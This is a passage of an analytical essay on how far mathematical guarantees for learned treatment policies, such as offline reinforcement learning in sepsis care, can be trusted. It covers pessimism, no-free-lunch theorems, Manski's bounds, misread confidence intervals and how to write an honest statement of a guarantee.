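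The correction can also remove up to about 27 per cent of a real benefit, by Rhee's estimate. That would reduce a true improvement of 0.0101 to 0.0074, so this loss doesn't explain most of the fall. Rhee still treats the correction as a stress test, not as proof that the policy has no effect.

Rhee also compared two ways of estimating how much a policy improves value. The improvement read directly from the trained program was 5 to 131 times as large as the one estimated by fitting a separate value function to the finished policy. The second method is safer but still needs assumptions about the model. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement between methods only as a diagnostic, because different methods can share the same false assumption.

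### The vasopressin rule and a trial

Readers have been more cautious about the vasopressin study described at the start, in which Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that a learned rule would do better than doctors. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the rule would have added vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors added it. Guidelines suggest adding it at about 0.25 to 0.50. The review describes the best timing as uncertain and does not treat the rule as having settled it.

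*ABC’S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians read such studies, notes that the reported effect on mortality was larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs died 0.95 times as often as other patients. The 95 per cent interval was 0.87 to 1.04, so for every 100 deaths without these drugs, there might be 87 to 104 with them. The guide recommends caution but doesn't dismiss the result, because some studies suggest that the benefit depends on choosing the right patients and time.

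A randomised trial is now testing when to add vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies. Doctors are advised to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and to wait until it reaches 0.4 under the other. The trial compares deaths within 28 days.

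The trial doesn't test the learned rule, which uses each patient's condition to decide when to start instead of applying one threshold to everybody. If the lower threshold saves more lives, that would support starting vasopressin earlier in general, but it would not show that the rule picks the right moment for each patient or that it would beat a simple instruction to start at 0.1.

### Proving one method and using another

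The AI Clinician study also uses the language of a proof to describe a method that the proof doesn't cover. In a figure caption, the researchers write that once they had built a few models, a higher value than the doctors' was "guaranteed", within the accepted risk. They cite high-confidence policy improvement, the 2015 method that accepts a new policy only if a lower bound on its return is high enough. Some versions of that method use bounds that hold for any number of patients if the importance weights are right.

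Komorowski and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, which measures how much the estimate varies across many new datasets drawn, with repetition, from the original one. The bootstrap has no such guarantee for small samples. At the clinic with three treatments, for example, treatment C worked for all four patients who received it. Every bootstrap dataset drawn from those four patients also has four successes, so the lower bound is 100 per cent, whereas the exact interval extends down to just under 40 per cent.

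The researchers disclosed that their intervals might be biased, but argued that the bootstrap was safe enough for medicine. That is hard to accept when a similar policy had an effective sample of about 25 patients. They also selected the best of 500 lower bounds, and the best of many bounds tends to be too high. Their second set of records is a good check for this error, but not for confounding that affects both sets.

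The same substitution occurs elsewhere. Researchers who set SPIBB's threshold by hand can't rely on the theorem that requires millions of records per state-action pair. The proof for a language-model method described as "provably robust" depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Neither example is known to have misled a hospital or a customer, but someone writing a product description could easily keep "provably" and leave out the conditions.

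### Was it right 98 per cent of the time?

Imperial College London also announced that the AI Clinician matched or improved on the doctors' decisions "98 per cent of the time". Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) repeated the figure and attributed it to the published findings, but the main text of the paper does not include it.

Nobody could have measured the 98 per cent figure directly. The doctors gave close to the recommended dose of fluids only about 36 per cent of the time. For the figure to be a count of decisions, the program's dose would have to be both different from the doctors' and better in at least 62 per cent of cases. The records can't show this, because those patients never received the recommended doses.

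The figure may instead be the share of bootstrap resamples in which the program's average was at least as high as the doctors'. This is a guess, but the distinction is important. Suppose a new policy makes a better decision than doctors for 55 patients in 100 and a worse one for the other 45, with gains and losses of equal size. In a dataset of 400 such patients, the policy would have the higher average in about 98 per cent of resamples, even though it makes the better decision for only 55 per cent of patients.

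Even the average was less certain than it appeared. Komorowski and colleagues kept the program's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings of the patients. The program's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4 per cent of these comparisons. A 95 per cent interval that accounts only for which patients were in the sample omits the uncertainty from how they were grouped.

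Medical papers that describe uncertainty from conformal prediction as "personalised" make a related mistake by presenting a rate over many patients as a fact about one patient.

### Selling a result outside its data

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of misleading customers about its AI Content Detector, a program that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Workado had advertised the detector as 98 per cent accurate. According to the complaint, independent tests found that it was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content.

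According to the complaint, the problem was a mismatch between the training data and the advertised use. Workado claimed that the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and other material. Inside Global Tech's *AI content detection company settles FTC allegations of misrepresentations* (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text generated by ChatGPT. CyberScoop adds that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public collection of AI models, rather than building or training it itself.

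An editor who used the detector on 1,000 articles would expect about 20 wrong answers at 98 per cent accuracy and about 470 at 53 per cent. Even if the 98 per cent figure were correct for academic abstracts, it would not help this editor.

Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* gives the lower figure as 53.2 per cent and describes it as the share of AI-generated text that the detector identified correctly, whereas the FTC's announcement calls it an accuracy rate. These measures can differ, because a detector that misses nearly half of all AI-generated text might still classify most human writing correctly. Workado settled the case, so no court has tested these allegations. The FTC's final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the accuracy of its detection products.

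A sound comparison can also be applied too broadly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. These comparisons use data from real roads, so they are more direct evidence than the hospital estimates. But each one is an average over the roads and conditions where the cars drove.

Suppose such a comparison found that driverless cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the miles were on freeways and that human drivers crash equally often on all roads. If the driverless cars crashed 90 per cent less often than people do on other roads, they could crash five times as often as people do on freeways and still have 80 per cent fewer crashes overall.

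These numbers are invented, but they show why you can't tell from an overall figure whether the cars are safe on freeways. A comparison that counts only crashes with injuries also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody.

Workado's accuracy rate and Waymo's crash rate are empirical benchmarks, and no proof limits how badly either system might perform in conditions its test left out.

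## Is a guarantee that rests on assumptions worth having?

A guarantee that rests on assumptions is worth having, mainly because it gives people a reason to prefer one method to another. But it gives a hospital a reason to trust a particular policy only if the hospital also has grounds, from outside the theorem, for believing the assumptions.

Suppose a guarantee rests on four assumptions, and a hospital thinks each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then only 41 per cent. Raising the theorem's confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent would hardly help, because that level accounts only for random variation in the data. The 80 per cent is also a guess, since some of these assumptions can fail without leaving any sign in the records. If an assumption fails, the learned policy may still be good, but the theorem gives no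 reason to expect it.

Even this sceptic can use the theorem's assumptions as a list of things to worry about. The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting how a conclusion changes as the assumptions get weaker. A more radical sceptic would deny that any learning method deserves more trust than any other, and can cite a family of proofs in support.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain these proofs with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. The table shows how many of the three predictions would be wrong under three rules, all of which predict T on the first day.

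| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, as do all 128 possible rules. This is because a rule is either right or wrong on each day, which gives eight patterns, and exactly one history produces each pattern. So every rule, however sensible it looks, is wrong half the time on average over the eight histories.

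In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar results for programs that classify new cases. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, for example, tests several methods on records they weren't trained on and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. By Wolpert's argument, this is no more justified than picking the one with the most mistakes.

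Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it depends on giving every history the same weight. With equal weights, the third morning is as likely to be bad as good even after two tasty ones. All methods are then equally good because nobody can learn anything from the past. Wolpert argued that people who prefer one method must show that the real world favours it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights.

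Knowing a little about oatmeal is enough to make one rule better than the other. Suppose we know that it changes at most once in three days, so TNT and NTN are impossible. Over the six remaining histories, "same as yesterday" makes 7 mistakes in 18 predictions and "opposite of yesterday" makes 11.

A weaker conclusion holds even without the equal weights. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well, so each such method favours some situations over others.

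### Justifying a method relative to a model

Many standard learning methods require the user to supply a model as well as data. The model might be a list of candidate rules. Empirical risk minimization, probably the most common method, picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the data.

If the list has |F| rules and there are n independent records from the same population as the new cases, the chosen rule's expected error rate is at most √(ln|F|/(2n)) above that of the best rule on the list. With ten rules and 1,000 records, that is 3.4 percentage points. The bound holds whichever rules the user supplies. By the same mathematics, picking the rule with the most mistakes leads to nearly the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore consider the usual method, but not its opposite, justified relative to any list that isn't too large for the number of records.

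This leaves the choice of list open. If the best of the ten rules is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the guarantee still holds when the method returns one that is wrong 43 per cent of the time. A user who is unsure which list to use can compare several by cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound under which choosing among 100 methods with 10,000 records adds at most about two percentage points to the expected error of the best one. But somebody still has to choose the 100 methods, and the justification eventually reaches assumptions that no machine learned from data. The philosopher David Hume's problem of induction remains. Logic doesn't rule out that the future will differ from the past, and defending learning from the past on the grounds that it has worked so far assumes the point in question.

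Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow other philosophers in arguing that people don't need one general assumption that nature is regular. Each inference relies on its own local assumptions, such as that a drug's effect doesn't depend on the day of the week, and people can examine these one at a time. This seems to describe medicine accurately, although each local assumption still needs support. The argument fits deep neural networks less well, because it is often unclear which parts belong to the method and which to the model.

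Offline learning depends more on a correct model than ordinary prediction does. In ordinary prediction, a poor list of candidate rules only lowers the standard of comparison, because the method still comes close to the best rule on the list. In the pessimistic theorem for sequences of decisions, the guarantee can fail if the model leaves out some bad policy's value function. The theorem therefore justifies the method only when the model is correct in the required ways, and a hospital can't easily use cross-validation to find such a model.

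### Simpler models and stronger promises

A shorter list of rules gives a stronger guarantee. With 1,000 records, the bound is 8.3 percentage points for a million rules, 3.4 for ten and zero for one. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) asks whether results like this justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

They do so only in a limited sense, because it is the list that is simple, and a short list may contain very complicated rules. For infinite lists, theorists use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "high risk if blood pressure is below t" can label one patient either way. But if two patients have pressures of 80 and 100, no value of t makes only the patient at 100 high-risk, so the VC dimension is 1. A family of sine waves also has a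 single adjustable number, yet its VC dimension is infinite, because the waves can oscillate fast enough to fit any labels.

Sterkenburg argues that people who want a strong guarantee should express what they know as the simplest class they honestly can. Honesty matters because a strong guarantee doesn't ensure a good rule. A class with only one rule has a perfect guarantee, since the method is certain to find the best rule in it, but that rule may be terrible. In offline learning, a modeller can improve the bound by shrinking the function class, but this makes realizability less likely. The final report then shows a smaller error bound under an assumption that is still called realizability, so a reader may not notice that it is less likely to hold.

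Sterkenburg also points out that, strictly, these guarantees imply nothing about the selected rule except that a reliable method selected it.

### Schurz's defence of the best available method

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, gives a different answer to Hume in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He accepts that nobody can prove induction reliable, but argues that a form of it is still the best method available to us. He considers a forecaster who can see the predictions and past records of several methods, which might include statistics, a hunch and a fortune-teller. The forecaster predicts an average of their predictions, weighted towards the methods that have done better so far.

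In a standard version of the theorem, forecasts lie between 0 and 1, and a forecast's error is its distance from the outcome. After n predictions, the forecaster's average error exceeds that of the best of the m methods by at most √(ln m/(2n)). With ten methods and 1,000 predictions, this bound is 0.034, the same as for the list of ten rules. But this version doesn't assume that the cases are independent or that the future resembles the past. It holds in every possible history, including one in which the fortune-teller is always right, because the forecaster would soon follow the fortune-teller. Schurz adds that ordinary induction has had the best record so far, which gives us a reason to rely on it now.

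An obvious objection is that the best available method may still be bad. If every method on the list has an average error of at least 0.45, the forecaster can promise an average error of about 0.48 at best, which is hardly better than forecasting 0.5 every day. Schurz can reply that someone who has to make a forecast has no better option. That is a good reply for a person who must choose from the list, but a much weaker reason to deploy a new policy, because a hospital can usually leave the decision to its doctors and collect more evidence.

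The theorem also requires feedback on every option, which hospitals don't get. After each morning's oatmeal, the forecaster knows how well every method predicted it. But after treating a patient with drug A, a doctor doesn't know how drug B would have worked, and an offline program gets no new feedback.

### Is pessimism the best use of the data?

Jin and colleagues make a similar claim about pessimism. They call the resulting policy the "best effort" that a dataset allows, because they prove that no method has a much better worst case. Besides their linear model, they assume only that the records come from the problem the policy will face, with each outcome depending on the recorded situation and action. They call this assumption minimal, but unrecorded factors such as frailty can violate it in hospital records.

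Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the claim in the simplest setting, a single choice among several treatments. They consider rules that score each treatment by its observed average plus α/√n, where n is its number of records. A negative α gives pessimism, an α of zero picks the treatment with the highest average, and a positive α gives optimism, which picks the treatment with the highest upper bound. As long as α isn't too large in either direction, all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method has a much smaller worst-case loss.

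The clinic with three treatments illustrates why. A pessimist gives everyone B, while an optimist gives everyone C, which has worked for all four patients who tried it. If C works for 90 per cent of patients, the pessimist loses 0.22 compared with the best treatment and the optimist loses nothing. If C works for 40 per cent, the optimist loses 0.28 and the pessimist loses nothing. Either rule can do badly, and the largest possible loss depends mainly on how few records the rarest treatment has.

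Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any method, there are problems where some other minimax-optimal method does better by as large a factor as you like. This result resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't depend on weighting all problems equally.

The disagreement with the earlier results is smaller than it looks. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares Xiao and colleagues' result with a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that favours pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the coverage coefficient of the best policy before looking for the worst case, and Xiao and colleagues don't. If the clinic could assume that the best treatment's coefficient is at most 26, C couldn't be the best treatment, because its coefficient is 2,601. The clinic would then gain nothing by being optimistic about C. The argument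 for pessimism therefore assumes that the data cover a good policy.

Doctors tend to use treatments that work, so this assumption is often plausible. Optimism beats pessimism only in the less common case where the log has many records of the bad treatments and few of the good ones. Xiao and colleagues support this with a calculation in which five of ten treatments, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one each. Pessimism has the better bound in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. This compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, but pessimism also did better in their simulations as the number of treatments grew. The calculation weights every selection equally, which is the kind of step that Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticise in Wolpert, although here it probably understates the case for pessimism.

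Xiao and colleagues also compare each method's loss with the difficulty of estimating how good the best treatment is when its identity is already known. Pessimism's loss stays within a logarithmic factor of that difficulty on every problem, but the other two rules' losses don't. Anyone who accepts this comparison as fair has a reason to prefer pessimism, though Xiao and colleagues present it as a description of when pessimism helps.

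### What counts as the worst case?

Pessimism maximises the worst-case return. A cautious person might instead prefer to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the loss compared with the best choice. Jiang and Xie give an example with two options where these aims lead to different decisions. Suppose the options are two drugs, and the first works for exactly 50 per cent of patients while the second works for between 20 and 80 per cent.

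| Decision | Lowest success rate | Largest loss compared with the best drug | Worst change from giving everyone the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Second drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

Maximising the worst-case return means giving everyone the first drug. If the goal is to minimise the worst-case regret, the two drugs are equally bad and tossing a coin halves the regret. The last column compares each decision with a fixed reference policy, here giving everyone the second drug, and by that measure making no change is best. Jiang and Xie note that this approach never does worse than the reference policy, provided that the true model is among those still consistent with the data. To compete with other policies as well, it needs data that cover the reference policy. The data usually do so if the reference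 is current practice.

The choice makes a large difference at the clinic. The earlier 95 per cent intervals put B's success rate between 0.623 and 0.777, and C's between 0.226 and 1. Under pessimism everyone gets B, whose success rate could be as much as 0.38 below C's. Minimising the worst-case regret reduces the largest possible average loss to 0.22 by giving C to about 41 per cent of patients, chosen at random, but few doctors would accept that on the evidence of four patients.

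Jiang and Xie regard these as matters of preference, and recommend judging each method by the measure it was designed to improve. Xiao and colleagues judged all the rules by regret, but pessimism does best almost by definition when the measure is worst-case return. This weakens the objection to pessimism, but it also makes "the best effort the data allow" a less impressive description, since someone had to decide first what counts as best.

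### Moving from pessimism to optimism

The answer also depends on how long the policy will be in use and whether the clinic can learn while using it. Sentenac and colleagues show that, for a single new patient, optimism and pessimism have similar worst-case losses compared with the best treatment. Compared with the old mix of treatments, however, the clinic's worst-case loss would be about 0.012 with pessimism and 0.5 with optimism, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

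With 10,000 new patients, optimism looks much better. Suppose an optimistic clinic starts with C and updates the intervals after each patient, while a pessimistic clinic always gives B and so never learns how well C works. If C works 40 per cent of the time, the optimistic clinic would give it to roughly 40 patients before mostly abandoning it, and would have about 11 fewer successes than the pessimistic clinic. If C works 90 per cent of the time, the optimistic clinic would keep using it and have about 2,200 more successes.

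Sentenac and colleagues designed an algorithm that switches between the two approaches. Before each patient, it calculates a budget from lower bounds on the results of earlier optimistic choices and a small allowance for each patient who gets or could still get the pessimistic choice. If the budget is positive, the next patient gets the optimistic choice, and otherwise the pessimistic one. A setting, also called α, controls the size of the allowance. A value of zero gives pure pessimism, and large values come close to pure optimism.

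At the clinic, with α = 1 and a confidence parameter of 0.001, the algorithm would give the next patient B if 12 or fewer patients remained, and C if 13 or more did. With α = 0.1, it would give C only if at least 128 remained. For 13 patients and α = 1, the algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 97 per cent, at most about nine fewer successes per hundred patients than the old mix. A second guarantee limits the loss compared with the best treatment to about what an optimistic algorithm would lose, plus a term that grows as α shrinks.

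The proofs cover only a fixed list of treatments whose results arrive before the next decision, although Sentenac and colleagues expect the idea to extend further. In their experiments, values of α between 0.1 and 1 gave the highest total reward. A clinic might want a lower value, because the first patients to get C take most of the risk and later ones get most of the benefit.

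## What would an honest statement of the guarantee say?

An honest statement would name the comparator, give the evidence for each assumption, and state the possible error in units the reader already uses. This is harder than it sounds, because even people who make statistical promises professionally misread simple ones.

### What readers take from "95 per cent"

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and asked people to mark six statements as true or false. All six were false, including the statement that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The 95 per cent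 is how often the method gives an interval that contains the true average over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average. The first-year students, who had never studied the subject, accepted 3.51. Fifty-nine per cent of the researchers accepted the statement about a 95 per cent probability, and only 3 per cent rejected all six.

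These figures look much like what guessing would produce. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six about 1.6 per cent of the time. The questionnaire had no true statements and no "don't know" option, so it can't separate people with a false belief from people with no idea. Miller and Ulrich also argued that some respondents may have read the statements in an unusual but correct way. The original team responds to this criticism in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals Response to Miller and Ulrich* (2016). Even so, the researchers did no better than beginners with a method that their profession's publication manual recommends.

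The 95 per cent in a guarantee about a learned policy is easy to misread in the same way. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this mistake with prediction sets, where people take the average coverage as a fact about the particular set they are looking at. None of this shows how doctors or patients would read such a number, though it would be surprising if they did much better than academic psychologists.

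### Explaining a mathematical guarantee to the public

Perhaps the closest evidence about the public comes from differential privacy, which adds random noise to data, or to statistics calculated from them, so that the published results reveal little about any one person. Changing one person's record provably makes no published result more than e^ε times as likely. (Here ε measures privacy loss, not the error in earlier sections.) With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 4 it is about 55. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that the guarantee ranges from perfect privacy to none, depending on ε, so people learn very little from the name of the method without the number, just as they learn very little from "near-optimal" without the error.

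The guarantee also comes in two versions. In the local version, people's own devices add the noise before sending anything. In the central version, an organisation collects the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can read everything. The proof covers the published results in both versions, so a reader who knows only that there is a proof can't tell which version was used.

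Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, ran two surveys about differential privacy, with 2,424 people in total, and collected 76 real descriptions of it from companies, news outlets and academic papers. Most didn't say which version of differential privacy they meant. The researchers condensed them into six typical descriptions. In the second survey, 1,208 people read one of these or none, then answered questions about who could get their data. Some descriptions made people more likely to think hackers couldn't get it, which is false for a central system. Calling the method the "gold standard" nearly doubled the odds of this belief, and promising "almost no risk" multiplied them by 2.6.

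A patient who reads that a program is "provably safe" could easily make the same kind of mistake and assume the proof covers side effects that the reward leaves out.

Numbers can help people understand a guarantee if they are presented in the right form. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 people to imagine a workplace survey in which an honest answer might get them into trouble with their manager. Some participants read how many out of 100 possible reports would make the manager suspect them if they took part, and how many if they didn't. Others saw five sample reports for each choice. The odds of a higher score on factual questions were 4.7 times as high for people who read the counts as for people who saw the samples, and 7.6 times as high for people who also saw a picture of the 100 reports with the counts. But people who got the counts didn't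 feel they understood the protection any better than people who got a standard explanation without numbers.

In *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024), 698 people answered five true-or-false questions about who could see their medical records. A short table listing each kind of viewer, with and without the protection, raised the average score by about one correct answer compared with the best existing text. Descriptions of how the noise works made no significant difference. One of them, which included a metaphor, made people feel that they understood more but did not significantly improve their scores. Across all participants, the correlation between actual and felt understanding was only 0.085. The table had an unfair advantage, because it contained the answers to exactly the questions in the test.

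For the clinic with three treatments, I take this to mean that patients need consequences and counts out of 100, and that most of them wouldn't benefit from an explanation of pessimism. The privacy studies help less with the assumptions, because their numbers came from a noise process that its designers fully understood, while the clinic's numbers could be wrong simply because its patients have changed.

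### A fair promise with unfair results

A statement can be accurate and well understood but still be about the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital promises that its lists of possible diagnoses contain the right diagnosis equally often for every group of patients, which most people would call fair.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this idea in randomised trials with 600 people. Participants guessed a person's job from a photograph shown for one second, a person's job from a short biography, or an actor's emotion from a voice recording. Some had no help, while others saw a prediction set with a target of 90 per cent coverage, which the researchers achieved either on average or separately for each group of people in the data. In the table, a benefit ratio of 1 means the sets helped participants equally with every group, and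 a higher ratio means they helped more with some groups than with others.

| Task | Coverage gap, ordinary sets | Coverage gap, equalised sets | Benefit ratio, ordinary sets | Benefit ratio, equalised sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage across groups made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. Lists for the harder groups had to be longer to include the right answer as often, and longer lists narrow the choice less. With photographs of older people, participants who saw the equalised lists did slightly worse than participants with no help, although that difference could be due to chance.

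Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists equally long instead, but their results only partly support this. For the biographies, a method whose lists had almost the same average length for women and men had a benefit ratio of 1.34. In medicine, equal length could also be dangerous, because the group with harder cases would get more lists without the right diagnosis.

Long lists can sometimes help. Jessica Hullman reports that in the image-labelling experiment mentioned earlier, the lists that slightly helped people with unfamiliar images averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. The participants in these trials weren't doctors, and several of the individual differences that Cresswell and colleagues measured were too small to be statistically significant. But a hospital that wants to promise fairness should at least measure what its doctors decide for each group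 with and without the lists.

### Weak assumptions first

The economist Charles Manski's law of decreasing credibility, set out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), is that a conclusion gets less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A researcher who wants a precise answer can nearly always get one by assuming more. Manski advises first reporting what follows from the data and weak assumptions, which is usually a wide range, and then adding stronger assumptions one at a time to show how the range narrows.

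Earlier sections assumed that the clinic chose between treatments A and B without regard to the patient, but a sceptic might not believe it. Of the 10,404 patients, 400 got B and it worked for 280 of them. Without that assumption, B might have failed for all of the other 10,004 or worked for all of them, so its success rate if all 10,404 had received it could be anything from 2.7 to 98.8 per cent. The same reasoning for A gives 57.7 to 61.6 per cent, a much narrower range because nearly everyone got A.

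| Assumption added | B's success rate minus A's |
|---|---|
| The records are correct | −59 to +41 points |
| Patients who got B were no healthier than the rest, and so no more likely to recover on either treatment | at least +0.7 points |
| The clinic chose treatments without regard to the patient | +0.7 to +19 points |
| Future patients will respond as the recorded ones did | the same range, now for future patients |

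From the second row on, the figures hold with 95 per cent confidence and also need independent outcomes.

The second row applies if doctors tended to save B for sicker patients, because the records then understate how good B is. The sceptic and the clinic can then agree that B is better even if they disagree about why certain patients got it. Somebody who suspects that B went to the healthier patients can accept only the first row, which doesn't settle whether B is better. Each reader can go down the table as far as they accept the assumptions. If the clinic published only the last row, it would show what Manski calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact conclusions that depend on assumptions with little support.

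### The clinic's statement in full

The clinic's marketing department might prefer this version:

> Our program is mathematically guaranteed to choose a near-optimal treatment for you, with 95 per cent confidence.

Somebody could cite a theorem to defend nearly every word of this statement. But "near-optimal" leaves out the comparator, and B falls 22 points short of the best treatment if C works for 90 per cent of patients. "For you" presents an average as a promise to the individual. Most readers will take the 95 per cent as the chance that the program is right about them. "Mathematically guaranteed" leaves out every assumption in the table above.

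A better statement needs an entry for everything the sentence leaves out. To fill in the entries, suppose the clinic gave patients whichever treatment was in stock, and a second doctor has rechecked some of the charts.

| Item | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Give everyone treatment B. |
| Comparator | Giving everyone A, which worked for 60 in every 100 patients in our records. Neither A nor B may be the best treatment there is. |
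| Result | With 95 per cent confidence, B works for between 0.7 and 19 more patients in every 100 than A does. The 95 per cent is how often our method gives a correct range. |
| Population | An average over adults with this condition at this clinic. We promise nothing to any one patient. |
| System in use | The same fixed rule that we analysed. If doctors make exceptions, the result doesn't cover them. |
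| Outside the data | We have tried C on four patients and D on none, so we make no useful promise about either. Our records include no children and no pregnant patients, and their doctors decide without the rule. |
| Withdrawal | We count successes after every 400 patients. If there are fewer than 240, we withdraw the claim and review the policy. |

The assumptions go in a separate table because readers need to see which ones someone has tested, which the clinic can only argue for, and which it merely assumes.

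| Assumption | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcomes are right | Tested | A second doctor rechecked 300 charts and found two errors. |
| Treatment didn't depend on the patient | Argued for | We used what was in stock. Ages and symptoms were similar in both groups, but patients may have differed in ways we didn't record. |
| One patient's outcome doesn't affect another's | Argued for | The condition isn't contagious. |
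| Future patients will respond as past ones did | Merely assumed | Only new results can show this. |

Two errors in 300 charts are compatible with a true error rate of about 2 per cent. If the rate were that high and every error made B look better than it is, the advantage of 0.7 points at the bottom of the range would disappear. So the clinic should either recheck more charts or admit that the direction of its result depends on very accurate records.

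The withdrawal rule lets the clinic detect a failure of the last assumption. If B still works for 68 per cent of patients, fewer than 240 successes in 400 would happen less than once in 1,000 checks. If B's success rate fell to 55 per cent, the clinic would detect the drop about 97 per cent of the time. The clinic has to include the threshold in the statement before the results come in, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad run.

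A clinic may use a disclaimer where a simple check would do. "We promise nothing to any one patient" is true and unavoidable. But if a fifth of the 400 patients who got B were over 70, the clinic already has 80 records for that group, enough to estimate B's success rate among them to within 15 percentage points. That would easily reveal a rate as low as the 28 per cent for older patients in the earlier example. A clinic that hasn't checked its records for such a group should have to say so.

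Several entries would be much less favorable for a neural network trained on hourly hospital records. Steier warns that applying a guarantee for linear models to features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. The hospital would have to write under "system in use" that the proof covers a different method, and it might have to report under "result" a possible error larger than the whole scale of rewards. In that case, the honest entry is "no guarantee", followed by the estimate and the effective number of patients behind it. If the method tests its own assumptions and abstains when they fail, the hospital can mark those assumptions as tested.

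### A short form for patients and a long one for auditors

Few patients want either of those tables. The reader studies suggest something closer to this:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| People it worked for | 60 in 100 | 70 in 100 |
| What the true number could be | 58 to 62 in 100 | 62 to 78 in 100 |
| People who have had it here | 10,000 | 400 |

> We usually offer B, because it has worked for more people. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will work for you. We have much less experience with B than with A. These numbers don't apply to children or during pregnancy. You can ask for A instead.

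It uses the same denominator throughout because people are bad at comparing 1 in 10 with 10 in 100. It also leaves out the confidence level. That is a real loss, but Hoekstra and colleagues give little reason to think including the level would inform anyone.

Nobody has tried this form on patients, and the clinic should do so before relying on it. It could ask patients whether statements such as "B works for at least 95 per cent of people" are true or false. Asking them whether the leaflet was clear would be nearly worthless, because Smart and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well people felt they understood and how well they actually did.

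An auditor needs the full details. According to *We Need a Standard* (2025), the specialists consulted unanimously wanted a standard label for differential privacy to include the privacy parameters. For the clinic, the auditor's version would contain both tables from the full statement and the table with the layers of assumptions. It would also include the raw counts, the records that the clinic excluded, how it divided the 5 per cent chance of error among three treatments, and the number of other policies it tried first. That number is easy to leave out, but it matters because the best of many policies tends to look better than it is. With all this, an auditor should be able to recalculate the 0.7 without asking the clinic for anything.

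### Where such a statement could go

Several existing documents could include parts of this statement. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, covering its intended uses, test data and results for different groups. These details cover the population and some of what lies outside the data. Model cards have no standard place for a comparator or for the status of each assumption, and developers usually decide how much to include.

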